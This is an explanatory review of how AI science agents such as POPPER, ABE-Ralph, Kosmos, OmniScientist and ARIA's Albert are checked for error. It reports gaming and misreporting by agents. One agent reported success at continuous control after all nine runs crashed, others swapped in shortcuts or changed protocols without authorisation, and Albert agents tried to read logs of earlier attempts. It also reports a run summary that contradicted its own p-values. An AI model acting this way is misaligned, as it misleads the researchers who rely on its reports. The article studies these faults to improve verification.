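The system is named after the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that scientists can refute hypotheses but never prove them. Popper wanted scientists to try to refute their own hypotheses, whereas POPPER supports a claim by refuting the null hypothesis. Its error control also has a different origin. Rubin (2025) argues that inflated error rates from repeated testing are a problem in the error-statistical philosophy of science, but not in Popper's approach, which centres on theories.

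### Why stopping at a good result causes errors

A *Type I error* is rejecting a true null hypothesis, which here means accepting a false claim. Researchers choose α, the highest rate of such errors they will tolerate. If α is 0.1, they can run one test and reject the null hypothesis when the p-value is 0.1 or less, because a valid p-value is that low at most 10 per cent of the time when the null hypothesis is true.

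This no longer works if an agent looks at each result before deciding whether to run another test, a practice known as *optional stopping*. Each extra test adds another chance of a false positive, and the risk reaches 41 per cent over five independent tests at this threshold.

Pooling the p-values does not solve the problem by itself. Fisher's method, a standard one, multiplies the p-values and calculates how often chance would produce such a small product. It is valid for a fixed number of independent tests. But suppose an agent checks for significance after one test and, if the result is not significant, runs a second and pools the two. It has a 10 per cent chance of accepting a false claim at the first check and a further 4.7 per cent chance at the second. Every extra check adds to the total.

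### Multiplying e-values

POPPER avoids this by converting each p-value into an *e-value*, a number that is never negative and whose average is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. In *POPPER*, a talk on the system, Jin (2025) compares e-values to wealth. If a gambler starts with one pound and bets everything each round at odds that are fair or worse, the chance of ever reaching ten pounds is at most one in ten, whatever rule the gambler uses to decide when to stop.

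The conversion uses a formula with one adjustable constant κ, between 0 and 1:

e = κ p^(κ−1)

With κ = 1/2, this becomes e = 1/(2√p). If the null hypothesis is true and p is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the average of e is the integral of 1/(2√p) from 0 to 1, which is 1.

POPPER multiplies the e-values and rejects the null hypothesis when the product reaches 1/α. For example, p-values of 0.01 and 0.04 give e-values of 5 and 2.5, and their product is 12.5. This passes the threshold of 10 for α = 0.1 but not the threshold of 20 for α = 0.05. The agent could then run a third test, and a p-value of 0.097 or lower would take the product past 20. But a p-value above 0.25 would lower the product, and a p-value of 1 would halve it.

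POPPER needs stronger evidence because it lets the agent stop at any time. A single test can pass at α = 0.1 only if its p-value is 0.0025 or less. If the agent had committed to exactly two independent tests, Fisher's method would have given the pair above a combined p-value of 0.0035, which is significant even at α = 0.05. Jin acknowledges that e-values can make POPPER conservative.

Huang and colleagues' published runs all fit κ = 1/2. The table shows the GRAP2 run, in which OpenAI's o1 model served as the agents. The e-values and products are calculated from the formula, and the last product matches the published 20.944.

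| Round | Test | p-value | e-value | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Correlation between the two genes' activity across tissues | 0.031 | 2.84 | 2.84 |
| 2 | Whether tissues without GRAP2 activity also lack interleukin-2 activity | 0.183 | 1.17 | 3.32 |
| 3 | Correlation after adjusting for a gene that is active in all tissues | 0.028 | 2.99 | 9.91 |
| 4 | Correlation compared with that of 500 random genes | 0.056 | 2.11 | 20.94 |

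A run on another gene, ZAP70, fits the formula only with an extra assumption. The formula turns the run's three published p-values (1.0, 0.0088 and 0.00047) into a product of about 61, but the published figure is 30.78, about half that. Another test in the run has no published p-value. POPPER probably counted it as 1, which would halve the product.

### What the guarantee requires

The guarantee depends on three assumptions:

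- *Implication.* If the main null hypothesis is true, the null hypothesis of every individual test is also true.
- *Valid e-values.* When a test's null hypothesis is true, its e-value averages at most 1, even given everything the agents have learned from earlier rounds. The agents' training must also be independent of the data.
- *Stopping.* The decision to stop uses only the data seen so far.

Let W₀ = 1 and let Wᵢ be the product of the first i e-values. If the main null hypothesis is true, the implication assumption makes each test's null hypothesis true, so the assumption of valid e-values gives

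average of Wᵢ, given the earlier data = Wᵢ₋₁ × (average of eᵢ, given the earlier data) ≤ Wᵢ₋₁

On average, then, the product never grows. A theorem by the mathematician Joseph Doob extends this to any stopping rule that meets the third assumption, so the final product W also averages at most 1. Markov's inequality says that a quantity that is never negative can reach 1/α with probability at most α times its average. Therefore

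P(W ≥ 1/α) ≤ α × (average of W) ≤ α

The tests do not have to be independent or alike, and the agent can choose each one after seeing earlier results. Huang and colleagues stress that an arbitrary language model will not naturally satisfy the assumptions, so they also measured how often POPPER makes errors in practice.

### Error rates and power

Huang and colleagues used two collections of hypotheses. *TargetVal* contains claims that a gene regulates one of two immune proteins, interleukin-2 or interferon-gamma. Agents test these claims on 22 tables with about 85 million records. The correct answers came from a large CRISPR gene-editing experiment. *DiscoveryBench* has 86 hypotheses from published research in six fields, including sociology, economics and engineering.

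The researchers created false claims by shuffling columns of the data so that any real relationship disappeared. They used 20 true and 50 false claims for TargetVal, and equal numbers of each for DiscoveryBench. The agents ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with at most five tests per claim on TargetVal and three on DiscoveryBench. The table gives the percentage of false claims that each system accepted at α = 0.1, and its *power*, the percentage of true claims it accepted. The figures are averages of five runs.

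| System | False claims accepted: DiscoveryBench | Interleukin-2 | Interferon-gamma | Power: DiscoveryBench | Interleukin-2 | Interferon-gamma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| POPPER | 10.3 | 8.2 | 8.5 | 63.8 | 58.0 | 59.1 |
| Without the relevance checker | 13.4 | 34.0 | 30.0 | 61.0 | 89.7 | 71.7 |
| With Fisher's method in place of e-values | 31.1 | 26.4 | 17.3 | 74.1 | 80.0 | 65.0 |
| With likelihood ratios estimated by the model | 15.2 | 1.6 | 18.0 | 42.8 | 18.5 | 35.7 |
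| Without step-by-step work on the code | 14.0 | 10.5 | 9.0 | 54.4 | 52.6 | 45.0 |
| A general-purpose agent (ReAct) | 7.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 38.3 | 1.0 | 2.0 |

POPPER's error rate was below 10 per cent on both TargetVal tasks. On DiscoveryBench it was slightly above 10 per cent, but the excess was smaller than the variation between runs. Fisher's method accepted more true claims than POPPER, but also about two to three times as many false ones. Removing POPPER's relevance checker roughly quadrupled the error rate on the interleukin-2 task, even though the calculation for combining the evidence stayed the same.

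The general-purpose agent avoided errors on TargetVal by accepting almost no claims. On the interleukin-2 task, the best general-purpose agent, which used o1 to write code, accepted 25 per cent of true claims and 1.3 per cent of false ones.

The choice of model mattered even more. With Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model, POPPER accepted 78 per cent of the false interleukin-2 claims. With o1, it accepted only 3.1 per cent, but its power fell to 33.6 per cent. The formula was the same each time, so Haiku must have proposed irrelevant tests or computed invalid p-values.

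Shuffling guarantees that a claim is false in the data, but it makes the test easier than real research. In real tissue, two genes can be active together because immune cells use both, even if neither regulates the other. Shuffling removes these misleading correlations along with the meaningful ones. On unshuffled data, POPPER would probably wrongly accept genes as regulators of interleukin-2 more often than the table suggests.

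### Comparison with human scientists

Nine people with training in computational biology or bioinformatics each tested two interleukin-2 claims on the same data. They could use the internet and language models for general questions, but not to look up the claims. Two of them described themselves as beginners at analysing genetic data.

POPPER took about a tenth of the time the participants did, wrote 3.6 times as many lines of code and ran 2.5 times as many statistical tests. According to Jin's talk, POPPER and the participants each accepted 66.7 per cent of the true claims, with error rates of 11.1 per cent for POPPER and 22.2 per cent for the participants. There were only nine true and nine false claims, so the error rates differ by one claim. The comparison is good evidence that POPPER is faster, but it is far too small to show that POPPER is as accurate.

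### Tests that do not follow from the claim

The implication assumption is the hardest to check, because it concerns the meaning of a biological claim rather than a calculation. In a run on the gene LCP2, the first three rounds gave p-values of 1.0, 1.0 and 0.094, which brought the product of the e-values down to 0.41. The fourth round tested whether LCP2 is more active in immune tissues than in others. It gave a p-value of 0.00008 and an e-value of about 56, which raised the product to 22.7, and POPPER accepted the claim.

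The claim is true, but the deciding test supports it only weakly. Many genes are more active in immune tissues for reasons unrelated to interleukin-2, so the null hypothesis that LCP2 does not regulate interleukin-2 does not imply that LCP2 is equally active in all tissues. The design agent rejected the same kind of test for this reason in a run on another gene, RAB39A, but in the LCP2 run both the design agent and the relevance checker approved it.

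To evaluate the checker, three of the researchers rated 90 proposed tests on the same scale. They rated 77 per cent as strongly relevant, compared with about 85 per cent for the checker. The correlation between the two sets of ratings was 0.55, so the checker and the researchers could still differ considerably on individual tests. Huang and colleagues conclude that the checker needs better calibration and more expert knowledge.

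A language model also performs this check, so it may make the same mistakes as the design agent. The e-values cannot correct for those mistakes, because if a test's own null hypothesis is false for reasons unrelated to the claim, more data will make the claim look better supported.

### Tests that reuse the same data

One condition for valid e-values, listed in Jin's talk, is that no round may reuse data from an earlier one. The GRAP2 run did not meet this condition, because all four tests used the same measurements of the same two genes. A chance correlation between the two genes' activity in that table would have supported the claim in the first, third and fourth rounds. Multiplying the results therefore counts much of the same evidence several times.

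*Optimizing Social Utility in Sequential Experiments* (2026) gives a safer rule for such cases in its background on e-values. The product of independent e-values is a valid e-value, and so is a weighted average, but the average does not require independence as long as each e-value is valid on its own. The four GRAP2 e-values average only 2.3, far below the threshold of 10. According to the CRISPR experiment, GRAP2 does regulate interleukin-2, so POPPER reached the right answer, but with much weaker evidence than the product of 20.9 suggests.

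Reuse can weaken the guarantee, as in the extreme case where an agent repeats one identical test on the same data and multiplies the results. With five repeats at α = 0.1, the agent accepts any claim with a p-value up to 0.0995, so the error rate stays just within the limit. With ten repeats the cutoff rises to 0.158, and with unlimited repeats it approaches 0.25. At α = 0.05, five repeats are already too many, because the cutoff is 0.075. Huang and colleagues' experiments used α = 0.1 and at most five tests, so the strictness of the conversion may have hidden some of the effects of reuse.

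Information can also leak through the model's training. Huang and colleagues warn that a model trained on a dataset's contents can use that information to choose tests that will succeed. They recommend datasets that are unlikely to have appeared in training, but their own biology tables come from widely used public sources. The error rates in the table can't reveal this problem, because shuffling the data breaks its connection with anything the model has memorized.

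### Code that returns an invalid p-value

The third round of the GRAP2 run used a *permutation test*, which shuffles the data many times and counts how often the shuffled data show a correlation at least as strong as the real one. This happened in 14 of 500 shuffles, so the code reported 14/500, or 0.028. The standard calculation, which the first round's code used, adds one to both numbers and gives 15/501. The fourth round made a similar omission when it compared GRAP2 with random genes. Correcting both lowers the final product only from 20.9 to 19.9.

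The same omission would have been much more serious if none of the 500 shuffles had matched the real correlation. The code would then have returned a p-value of zero, the formula would have produced an infinite e-value, and POPPER would have accepted the claim regardless of the other results.

Something similar happened in the RAB39A run. The design agent proposed testing whether genetic variants near RAB39A affect immune traits related to interleukin-2. The execution agent instead tested whether the variants affect the activity of RAB39A itself in neutrophils, a type of white blood cell. The variants do affect it, with a p-value of about 3 × 10⁻¹³, but this does not imply that RAB39A regulates interleukin-2. The test's e-value was about 940,000, and POPPER accepted the false claim with a combined score of about a million. Huang and colleagues present this run as an example of a false positive.

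POPPER's developers also analysed 128 failed runs, using o1 to sort them by cause and checking 30 of its labels by hand. The most common problem was a misinterpreted p-value (35.9 per cent), followed by tests too weak to settle the claim (28.1 per cent), tests that did not follow from the claim (17.2 per cent) and incorrectly implemented tests (8.6 per cent). They found only one case of invented information and no sign that the agents had deliberately searched for significant results.

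An incorrect run can also count against a true claim. In the first round of the LCP2 run, the execution agent printed a shortened list of genes, did not find LCP2 or interleukin-2 in it, and concluded that the data were missing, although LCP2 had 54 entries in the table. It returned a p-value of 1, which halved the product. Treating a failed test this way makes POPPER less likely to accept a true claim, though it cannot help a false one. POPPER's design also allows it to discard a failed attempt and move on. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that this is valid only if the failure is unrelated to the result the test would have given.

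The written summary of the LCP2 run was also wrong. It described a strong correlation in the first round and significant physical interactions in the second, although both p-values were 1. The combined score was correct, but a reader of the summary would think that three kinds of evidence supported the claim instead of one.

### Testing many claims

Even if all three assumptions hold, many of the claims POPPER accepts can be false, as in Colquhoun's count of passes. If 10 per cent of claims are true and POPPER performs as it did on the interleukin-2 task, about 56 per cent of the claims it accepts will be false.

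Huang and colleagues suggest two ways to control errors when testing many claims. The first limits the chance of accepting any false claim by dividing α by the number of claims. Testing 100 claims at α = 0.1 would then require a product of 1,000 for each. The second, e-BH, limits the average share of false claims among those accepted. With 100 claims and a limit of 10 per cent, it would accept ten claims together if each had a product of at least 100. POPPER normally stops once the product reaches 10, so it would have to keep testing promising claims for longer. The researchers did not evaluate either method, but Jin said in April 2025 that a second version of POPPER with other guarantees was under way.

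*E-valuator* (2025) also applies sequential testing to agents' work more generally, using it to make verifiers (the programs or models that judge what an agent has done) more reliable. Fa and Culjak cite POPPER as proof that agents can look for faults in a claim instead of building a story around it, but they point out that POPPER has only worked with static databases. They also argue that a significant result on a single dataset does not verify a claim.

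POPPER could in principle use any experiment that produces a valid p-value, including a laboratory experiment. Huang and colleagues expect newly collected data to make the assumptions easier to satisfy. Measurements made after the agent designs the test cannot have appeared in its training, and each round can use a fresh sample. The agent would still have to choose an experiment whose result is relevant to the claim. For GRAP2, it could switch the gene off in some immune cells, leave it on in others as a control, and compare how much interleukin-2 the two groups produce.

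## Experiments that run but do not test the claim: ABE-Ralph and Kosmos

POPPER's code for RAB39A ran without an error but did not carry out the proposed test. The run lacked *fidelity*, which is how closely a run matches its intended test.

Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Execution*, looked for this problem in 30 attempts by AI agents to reproduce well-known machine-learning papers. They set four requirements for a reproduction, and a program can finish without an error and still meet none of them. The code must contain the paper's method; the data, training and baselines must stay relevant to the original experiment; the experiment must be able to test the main claim on the available hardware; and the results must be valid evidence for or against that claim.

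### A summarisation model without its pretraining

PEGASUS is a language model for summarising documents. Its developers pretrained it by removing important sentences from documents and training it to write them from the remaining text. They claimed that this pretraining produces better summaries. To test the claim, an agent can load the published pretrained weights, train the model a little further on a summarisation dataset, and compare it with other models.

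The agent in Yu and colleagues' experiment could not download the weights for PEGASUS, so it started from random weights and trained the model for three passes over 50,000 examples. The code ran, and PEGASUS scored 32 per cent below BERT and 55 per cent below BART, both comparison models. Taken at face value, these scores refute the developers' claim.

But this network had never received the pretraining the claim was about. After so little training, a network that starts from random weights will probably summarise badly whether or not pretraining helps. The likelihood ratio is therefore close to 1, and the low score is almost no evidence about the claim. The agent should have fixed the failed download, for example by trying again or finding another copy of the weights. Its change made the code run, but the experiment now measured how fast an untrained network learns.

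Low fidelity can also produce false support for a claim. One claim about PPO, a reinforcement learning method, concerns continuous control, such as moving the joints of a simulated robot. All nine of the agent's continuous-control runs crashed, but the agent still reported success at continuous control, based on a simpler task in which the program can only push a cart left or right.

The table gives four more of Yu and colleagues' cases.

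| Method | Claim to test | What the agent ran |
|---|---|---|
| Vision Transformer | With large-scale pretraining, it recognises images better than convolutional networks | Training from scratch on a small dataset, where the convolutional networks won |
| SimCLR | It learns better image features without labels than earlier methods | SimCLR alone, with the conclusion that it beat chance |
| DDIM | It generates images faster than an earlier method, DDPM | 4 of 12 planned conditions, none of them with DDPM |
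| ColBERT | It is good at finding relevant passages | Training without the difficult wrong answers that teach it to tell passages apart |

The Vision Transformer run could have been misleading even without bugs. The claimed advantage depends on large-scale pretraining, so it could not appear in an experiment that skipped pretraining. An agent that cannot do the pretraining itself can use published weights or report that it could not test the claim.

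Some agents also replaced a learned component with something simpler. In the main text, Yu and colleagues describe an agent reproducing retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up documents before it answers. The part that writes the answers failed to compile, so the agent substituted exact-match text lookups, which reached the target scores without any training. The appendix gives a different account, in which the model answered from memory when retrieval failed. It got 1.8 per cent of those answers right, compared with 42.1 per cent when retrieval worked. In either version, the experiment did not test the combination of retrieval and generation.

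### From a paper to a contract

Yu and colleagues' audit system, ABE-Ralph, first turns a paper into a *contract*, a structured file that lists what a faithful reproduction must contain. Their example contract covers Dense Passage Retrieval (DPR), which finds passages by comparing vectors. It gives the claim that DPR beats BM25, a keyword method, and names two datasets, the baseline and three metrics. For one metric, the share of questions with a correct passage among the top 20, it sets an expected value of 0.78 and an accepted range of 0.73 to 0.80. It also lists failure conditions and limits the work to 18 hours on a laptop graphics processor. A contract can also name critical modules, which are components that the code must include.

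The agent then works through eight steps:

1. It reads the contract and extracts the goals, constraints and metrics.
2. It finds the real datasets, and may not create synthetic ones.
3. It looks for official or verified code to build on.
4. It plans the model and the main program.
5. It runs the program on 5 to 10 samples to check data paths and memory.
6. It runs the full experiment and saves the metrics.
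7. It compares the results with the contract and writes a report. If the metrics file is missing, it tries to recover the numbers from the logs.
8. It saves reusable code for later projects.

The contract also limits repairs. If the graphics processor runs out of memory, an agent might shrink the images from 256 × 256 pixels to 64 × 64, which changes the experiment. ABE-Ralph is supposed to keep the image size and process fewer images at a time.

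After the eight steps, the agent can revise and rerun its code several times, and it stops early if it decides that the results support the hypotheses. This is optional stopping without the protection that e-values give POPPER.

### Three checks on the result

ABE-Ralph checks a finished run in three ways. The paper defines strict versions of these checks in formulas, but its pseudocode does much less.

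| Check | Formula | Pseudocode |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical | The method beats or loses to the baseline as in the original paper, with a score close to the original | The results file has entries for the dataset and the method |
| Semantic | The contract, results and logs agree | A Claude model reads the claims and the agent's report, and gives a verdict |
| Structural | The program's structure resembles that of the reference method and includes every critical module | The main program contains the critical modules |

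In the pseudocode, the final decision does not use the result of the numerical check. The structural check would not catch the PEGASUS error, because the network has the same layers with random weights as with pretrained ones. The DPR contract names no critical modules, so the structural check cannot test for them. Detecting errors therefore depends mostly on the semantic check, but the reviewing model receives only what the agent reports. The reviewer and the agent both run on Claude, so they may make the same mistakes. *Audit-Grade Harness for Agent-driven Scientific Computation Workflows* describes a system that can assign a different model to verification. The system also runs simulations on cloud computers, so the agent does not have to shrink them to fit a local machine.

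Yu and colleagues report a "robust execution rate" of 93 per cent for ABE-Ralph, but only 13 of the 30 runs (43 per cent) passed all three checks without a shortcut. The other 17 had 33 faults between them:

- 16 runs were incomplete.
- 6 had changed the experimental protocol without authorisation.
- 5 had left out or replaced a core part of the method or comparison.
- 4 reversed or weakened the original conclusion, mostly because of their small scale.
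- 2 saved their results under names that the checking software did not expect.

These faults vary a lot in seriousness. Writing "acc" instead of "accuracy" in a results file does not affect the science, and a missing dataset misleads nobody if the report mentions it. The share of runs with faults, 57 per cent, is therefore not the rate of false conclusions.

Yu and colleagues also compared ABE-Ralph with four other systems given equivalent instructions. It scored 58.8 out of 100 overall, ahead of Claude Code at 51.0 and a single language model at 30.8. This score mostly measures whether the software is well organised, reliable and complete. On a separate score for alignment with the original paper, ABE-Ralph got 90 and Claude Code 78. In another test, removing the instructions for semantic review lowered ABE-Ralph's average score by 5.5 points, while removing the numerical targets lowered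 it by only 0.7. This fits the other evidence that an agent can reach plausible numbers by a shortcut.

The strict numerical check has a different weakness, because it assumes the original result is correct. The DPR contract counts the run as a failure if BM25 matches or beats DPR, so a faithful experiment that contradicted the original paper would fail the audit. This is another case of the experimenters' regress. Trusting the original result is fairly safe for methods that many people have used successfully. But the check cannot work for a new claim, because nobody has an expected value to put in the contract.

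It is safer to test a check on both code known to be right and code known to be wrong. Geng, Huang and colleagues (2026) did this in *ScienceIDE* for software that simulates systems such as plasmas and oceans. They planted a defect in a working program and accepted the resulting task only if the original passed the scientific checks and the defective version failed them. Both versions usually run to the end, so an agent that only looks for crashes would miss the defect.

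Geng and colleagues then asked agents to repair defects or rebuild missing routines in 85 hard tasks, allowing an hour for each. The results had to match reference outputs that the agents could not see. The best system, which used Claude Fable 5.1, succeeded on 67.1 per cent of the tasks. Some failures came from running out of time rather than from scientific errors.

### An audit of 102 statements from Kosmos

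No reference output exists for a new discovery, so people have to judge the finished claims. Edison Scientific released Kosmos, an AI system for analysing scientific data, in November 2025. A scientist gives it a dataset and an objective, and it runs for up to 12 hours. In each cycle, its agents analyse the data and search the literature in parallel, then add their findings to a shared record that Kosmos uses to choose the next tasks. In an average run, Kosmos executes 42,000 lines of code and reads 1,500 papers. Every statement in its final reports cites an analysis notebook or a paper.

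In *Kosmos*, Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) took 102 statements from three reports they considered representative. They classified each statement as resting on data analysis, on the literature or on an interpretation that combined the two. Expert scientists then tried to reproduce each statement with their own analysis or find support for it in published work, without seeing the code or papers Kosmos had cited. The experts marked each statement as supported, refuted or, at first, "unsure". If they were unsure because the statement was unclear, the Kosmos team clarified it and asked for a definite verdict.

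The paper gives only percentages, but the counts below fit all of them.

| Basis of the statement | Accurate | Percentage |
|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 47 of 55 | 85.5 |
| Literature | 23 of 28 | 82.1 |
| Synthesis | 11 of 19 | 57.9 |
| All | 81 of 102 | 79.4 |

There were only 19 synthesis statements, so the true accuracy for that group could plausibly be anywhere from 36 to 77 per cent. If the statements were independent, a gap as large as the one between synthesis and data analysis would arise by chance about 2 per cent of the time. But they all came from three reports, so the evidence for a real gap is somewhat weaker than that.

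The experts worked separately from Kosmos, so their agreement is better evidence than a reading of its notebooks would have been. Their agreement does not show that the notebooks did what the reports described, because Kosmos could have reached a correct statement through faulty code. If the data were biased, an expert who analysed them could also have repeated Kosmos's mistake. Mitchener and colleagues add that the audit did not measure whether Kosmos had chosen the analyses most likely to yield something new or interesting.

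### Why interpretation fared worst

A synthesis can be wrong because one of the statements it combines is wrong. If it needs one correct data statement and one correct literature statement, and their errors are independent, both will be correct about 70 per cent of the time (0.855 × 0.821). That would explain much of the drop in accuracy even if Kosmos combined the statements perfectly.

The experts also noted that Kosmos's claims were often excessively strong, and Mitchener and colleagues suspect that it treats statistically significant results as scientifically valuable. In *Kosmos*, the company's announcement, Rodriques and Hinks (2025) say that the system often pursues findings that are statistically significant but scientifically irrelevant. In their experience, this is more likely the longer a run lasts, presumably because Kosmos runs more tests.

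Testing an interpretation may also require an experiment that nobody has run. In one project, Kosmos analysed chemicals in the brains of 17 mice, some of which had entered a protective, cooled state. Its estimates of the main chemical changes almost exactly matched an earlier human analysis (R² = 0.998). The cooled brains contained more of certain nucleotides, which cells can recycle from used parts or make from scratch. Kosmos found no strong correlation between these nucleotides and the raw materials for making new ones, and concluded that the cells were recycling.

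The human researchers had also suggested recycling, but the data could not rule out new production. The data showed how much of each chemical was present at one moment, not how fast the cells were making it. A cell can make and use up a chemical quickly without changing its level. Mitchener and colleagues acknowledge that the conclusion is therefore not definitive. The correlation analysis was a valid calculation, but measuring production would have required samples taken over time.

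For two other discoveries, Mitchener and colleagues gave Kosmos's own data-analysis agent the claim and the original data, and asked it to test the claim five times. Every run supported the claim. This shows that the calculation is repeatable, but the agent could have made the same mistake each time. The researchers also checked both claims on data from other studies, which is stronger evidence because a quirk of the original dataset is unlikely to recur there.

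### Matching a paper to its execution record

AI systems can also introduce errors when they write up a run. Google Research's *Science One Framework* notes that some AI research systems describe methods that differ from their code, or report scores that the code does not fully reproduce. *FabScore* (Zhao, Ng and colleagues, 2026) counts both as fabrications. Software can catch many false scores by comparing the paper with the run's output, but a mismatch between the described method and the code is much harder to detect.

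Li, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *OmniScientist*, built a two-stage check of this kind into a system that takes raw data and produces a paper. The system keeps an execution record, with the output of every program, the figures, and a list of all the tests it tried. Before writing begins, the *rigour check* rejects the experiment unless it meets several conditions:

- At least one program ran successfully and loaded the real dataset.
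- Every reported number appears in the output of a real run.
- If the agent reports several p-values, it corrects them for all the tests it ran, including those it later dropped.
- The main finding comes from an analysis that supported it.

Once the draft is written, the *claim check* compares every number in it with the record, then its claims with the recorded analyses. Software also removes overstatements that the system listed in advance as forbidden, and undoes any stylistic edit that changes a number or a claim.

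Li and colleagues tried the system on 36 public datasets, ranging from galaxy images to bird recordings. The rigour check rejected experiments 87 times. Sixty of those rejections were for which results the agent had presented or how it had ranked them, and only one was for a number that did not appear in the output. The agents copied numbers reliably but were worse at choosing which ones to emphasise, much as Kosmos was.

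The rules for selecting results keep a non-significant analysis out of the paper unless it is the main finding, though it remains in the record. The system left out 67 analyses this way and included 265, so a reader of the papers alone would get too favourable a picture. Applied literally, the rule would even remove a negative control that correctly showed no effect. One of the 36 experiments never passed the rigour check, but the system still wrote a full paper about it.

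### What the record cannot show

If a reported number matches the record, a program printed it, but that program may not have measured what the paper describes. Every score from the faulty PEGASUS run would have passed this check, because the agent did obtain those scores. The check also cannot detect wrong labels or biased samples in the dataset, because the record contains only what the programs did with the data they received.

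One of Li and colleagues' examples shows how a correct number can be misinterpreted. Their system examined 750 earthquake-monitoring recordings that a public dataset labels as noise, and found short, coordinated bursts of motion in 163 of them (21.7 per cent). Li and colleagues' tests make it unlikely that random noise produced so many. But a figure caption in their paper calls 21.7 per cent of the noise labels "real events". If that means earthquakes, the analysis did not establish it, because traffic or machinery could also cause such bursts. Checking only that the numbers match would not distinguish between the two descriptions, but comparing the times of the bursts with an earthquake catalogue would test the stronger claim.

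### What outsiders can inspect

Outsiders can look for these faults only if developers publish enough of the record. Ding and colleagues read the papers on 24 runnable research systems and recorded what each team had released. Twenty teams (83 per cent) had released code, but only nine (38 per cent) had released random seeds or execution traces (logs of what a system did). Only nine teams reported any method for checking whether their system's findings were new.

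Without a trace, it can be impossible to tell from the code which experiment the agent ran. For example, a program might try to load pretrained weights but fall back to random ones if the download fails. Someone reading the code would see both options but would need the trace to know which one the agent used.

Ding and colleagues also examined what triggered the next step in the nine systems that fed their results back. In seven, it was an internal score, such as a benchmark result or an automated review, so the system could continue without any outside test of its hypothesis. An eighth system's developers claimed a closed loop but had released no evidence of how the feedback worked. Only CAMEO, a 2020 materials system without a language model, used an external measurement to choose the next experiment. Another system, ChatBattery, used a laboratory only to confirm its final candidate.

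The figures for released material are more reliable than those for closed loops. One person classified the systems from full papers, and a second independently classified ten of them from their abstracts. The two agreed 90 per cent of the time on what the developers had released, but only 50 per cent on how autonomous a system was, which determines whether it counts as a closed loop. Some of the disagreement probably arose because abstracts leave out so much. Ding and colleagues found that 83 per cent of the systems had public code, but did not rerun it to check whether it worked.

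## Simulated worlds with hidden laws, and what simulators leave out

The experts who audited Kosmos had to work out for themselves whether each statement was true. A simulated world has an answer key, because somebody wrote its laws. Researchers can hide those laws from an AI system, let it experiment, and then compare its conclusions with the code.

A simulator stores the state of a system as numbers, such as the positions and speeds of some planets, along with a rule for how the state changes. It applies the rule over a short time step to get a new state, then repeats. If x is the state, f the rate of change that the rule gives and h the step, the simplest version is

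x(t + h) = x(t) + h f(x(t))

A simulator's output depends only on its rules, its starting state and calculation errors, so whether a run can refute a claim depends on whether the claim is about the simulated world or about nature. Suppose an agent claims that a force falls with the square of the distance, but doubling the distance in the simulator does not cut the force to a quarter. If the claim is about the simulated world, the run refutes it, provided that the code has no bugs. If the claim is about nature, the test also assumes that the simulator's equations are correct. The run may then show only that the programmer chose a different law, which could itself be wrong.

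### Albert and its fictitious instruments

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British research funder, built a system called Albert to test a common objection to AI scientists, which is that language models can only produce simple variations on rules they have already seen. In *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?*, Rowstron and Chadha (2026) placed Albert in five virtual worlds, based on chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics and causal relationships. Each world had about five rules, all unlike those on Earth, and between three and six fictitious instruments that acted on the world, measured it or did both.

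Albert splits the work into five roles. An Explorer makes the first measurements. A Theorist then proposes several hypotheses with experiments to test them, a Director picks one, and a Technician carries out the experiment without changing the plan. When the logs get too long for the model to read, a Chronicler condenses them. The cycle repeats until the Director submits a theory or 24 hours have passed.

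A model can't rely on recall in a world with invented laws. If it recites the textbook law of gravity where a different law holds, it will be wrong, so it has to experiment. ARIA keeps the rules secret so that they don't end up in the training data of later models. In early runs, some agents found the logs of previous attempts and tried to read them instead of working out the rules themselves, so Rowstron and Chadha had to isolate the runs from one another. They also worry that if models help to build such worlds, the worlds may suit the way models think.

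The tests covered GPT and Gemini models, ranging from Gemini 2.5 Pro to GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Each model had three runs per world, and only the best run counted. Graders based on both model families compared the submitted theory with the hidden rules and voted on how many the model had found. People checked many of the verdicts. The scoring gave no credit for partly correct rules and no penalty for false ones.

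| World | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Causal relationships | All but one | All |
| Chemistry | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Ecology, genetics and physics | At most 3 of 5 in each | At most 3 of 5 in each |

These results are good evidence against the strong form of the objection, since GPT-5.5 could not have looked up five chemical rules that exist nowhere else. They are weaker evidence that such a system would be reliable. A model that fully solves a world in a third of its runs has a 70 per cent chance of doing so at least once in three attempts, which would be scored as complete success. Rowstron and Chadha also point out that a model that finds three rules and invents two false ones may score the same as a model that finds only the three, though its theory would be much less useful to a scientist.

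ARIA also gave Albert the engineering problem of choosing the amounts of 40 ingredients that make the best material. Measurements were noisy, but the final score used the material's true quality, with points deducted for every experiment after the fifteenth. In some configurations, Albert could write and run its own code, which by itself helped surprisingly little. With code, Gemini 3.1 found the best materials on average but used about 159 experiments per attempt, compared with about 35 for GPT-5.4. Many of Gemini's programs were sensible in principle but too large to finish in the time and memory available.

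### Altered laws of physics in NewtonBench

ARIA's worlds are secret, so outsiders cannot repeat the test. *NewtonBench* (Zheng, Tam and colleagues, October 2025) is a public alternative that alters 12 known laws of physics to make 108 new ones. It writes each law as a tree of variables, numbers and operations, then changes parts of the tree. In Newton's law of gravity, for example, the exponent of the distance might change from 2 to 1.5. Doubling the distance then divides the force by 2.83 instead of 4, so two measurements are enough to expose a model that answers from memory. *NewtonBench* also changes the units of the physical constant so that the units on both sides of the equation still match.

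Each law appears in three settings, for a total of 324 tasks. In the easiest setting, the agent chooses the inputs, such as two masses and a distance, and sees the law's output directly. In the other two, the law is part of a larger system. The agent might see only how an object moves, and have to work back to the force using other equations given in the task.

The main score is symbolic accuracy, the share of tasks in which the submitted equation has the right form, whatever the values of its constants. A language model judges the form, and it agreed with human experts 98.3 per cent of the time. The table gives the scores of six of the 11 models, with and without a tool for running Python code.

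| Model | Accuracy without code (%) | Accuracy with code (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 75.9 | 73.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.4 | 63.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50.6 | 40.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 43.4 | 37.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 30.9 | 33.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5.8 | 18.9 |

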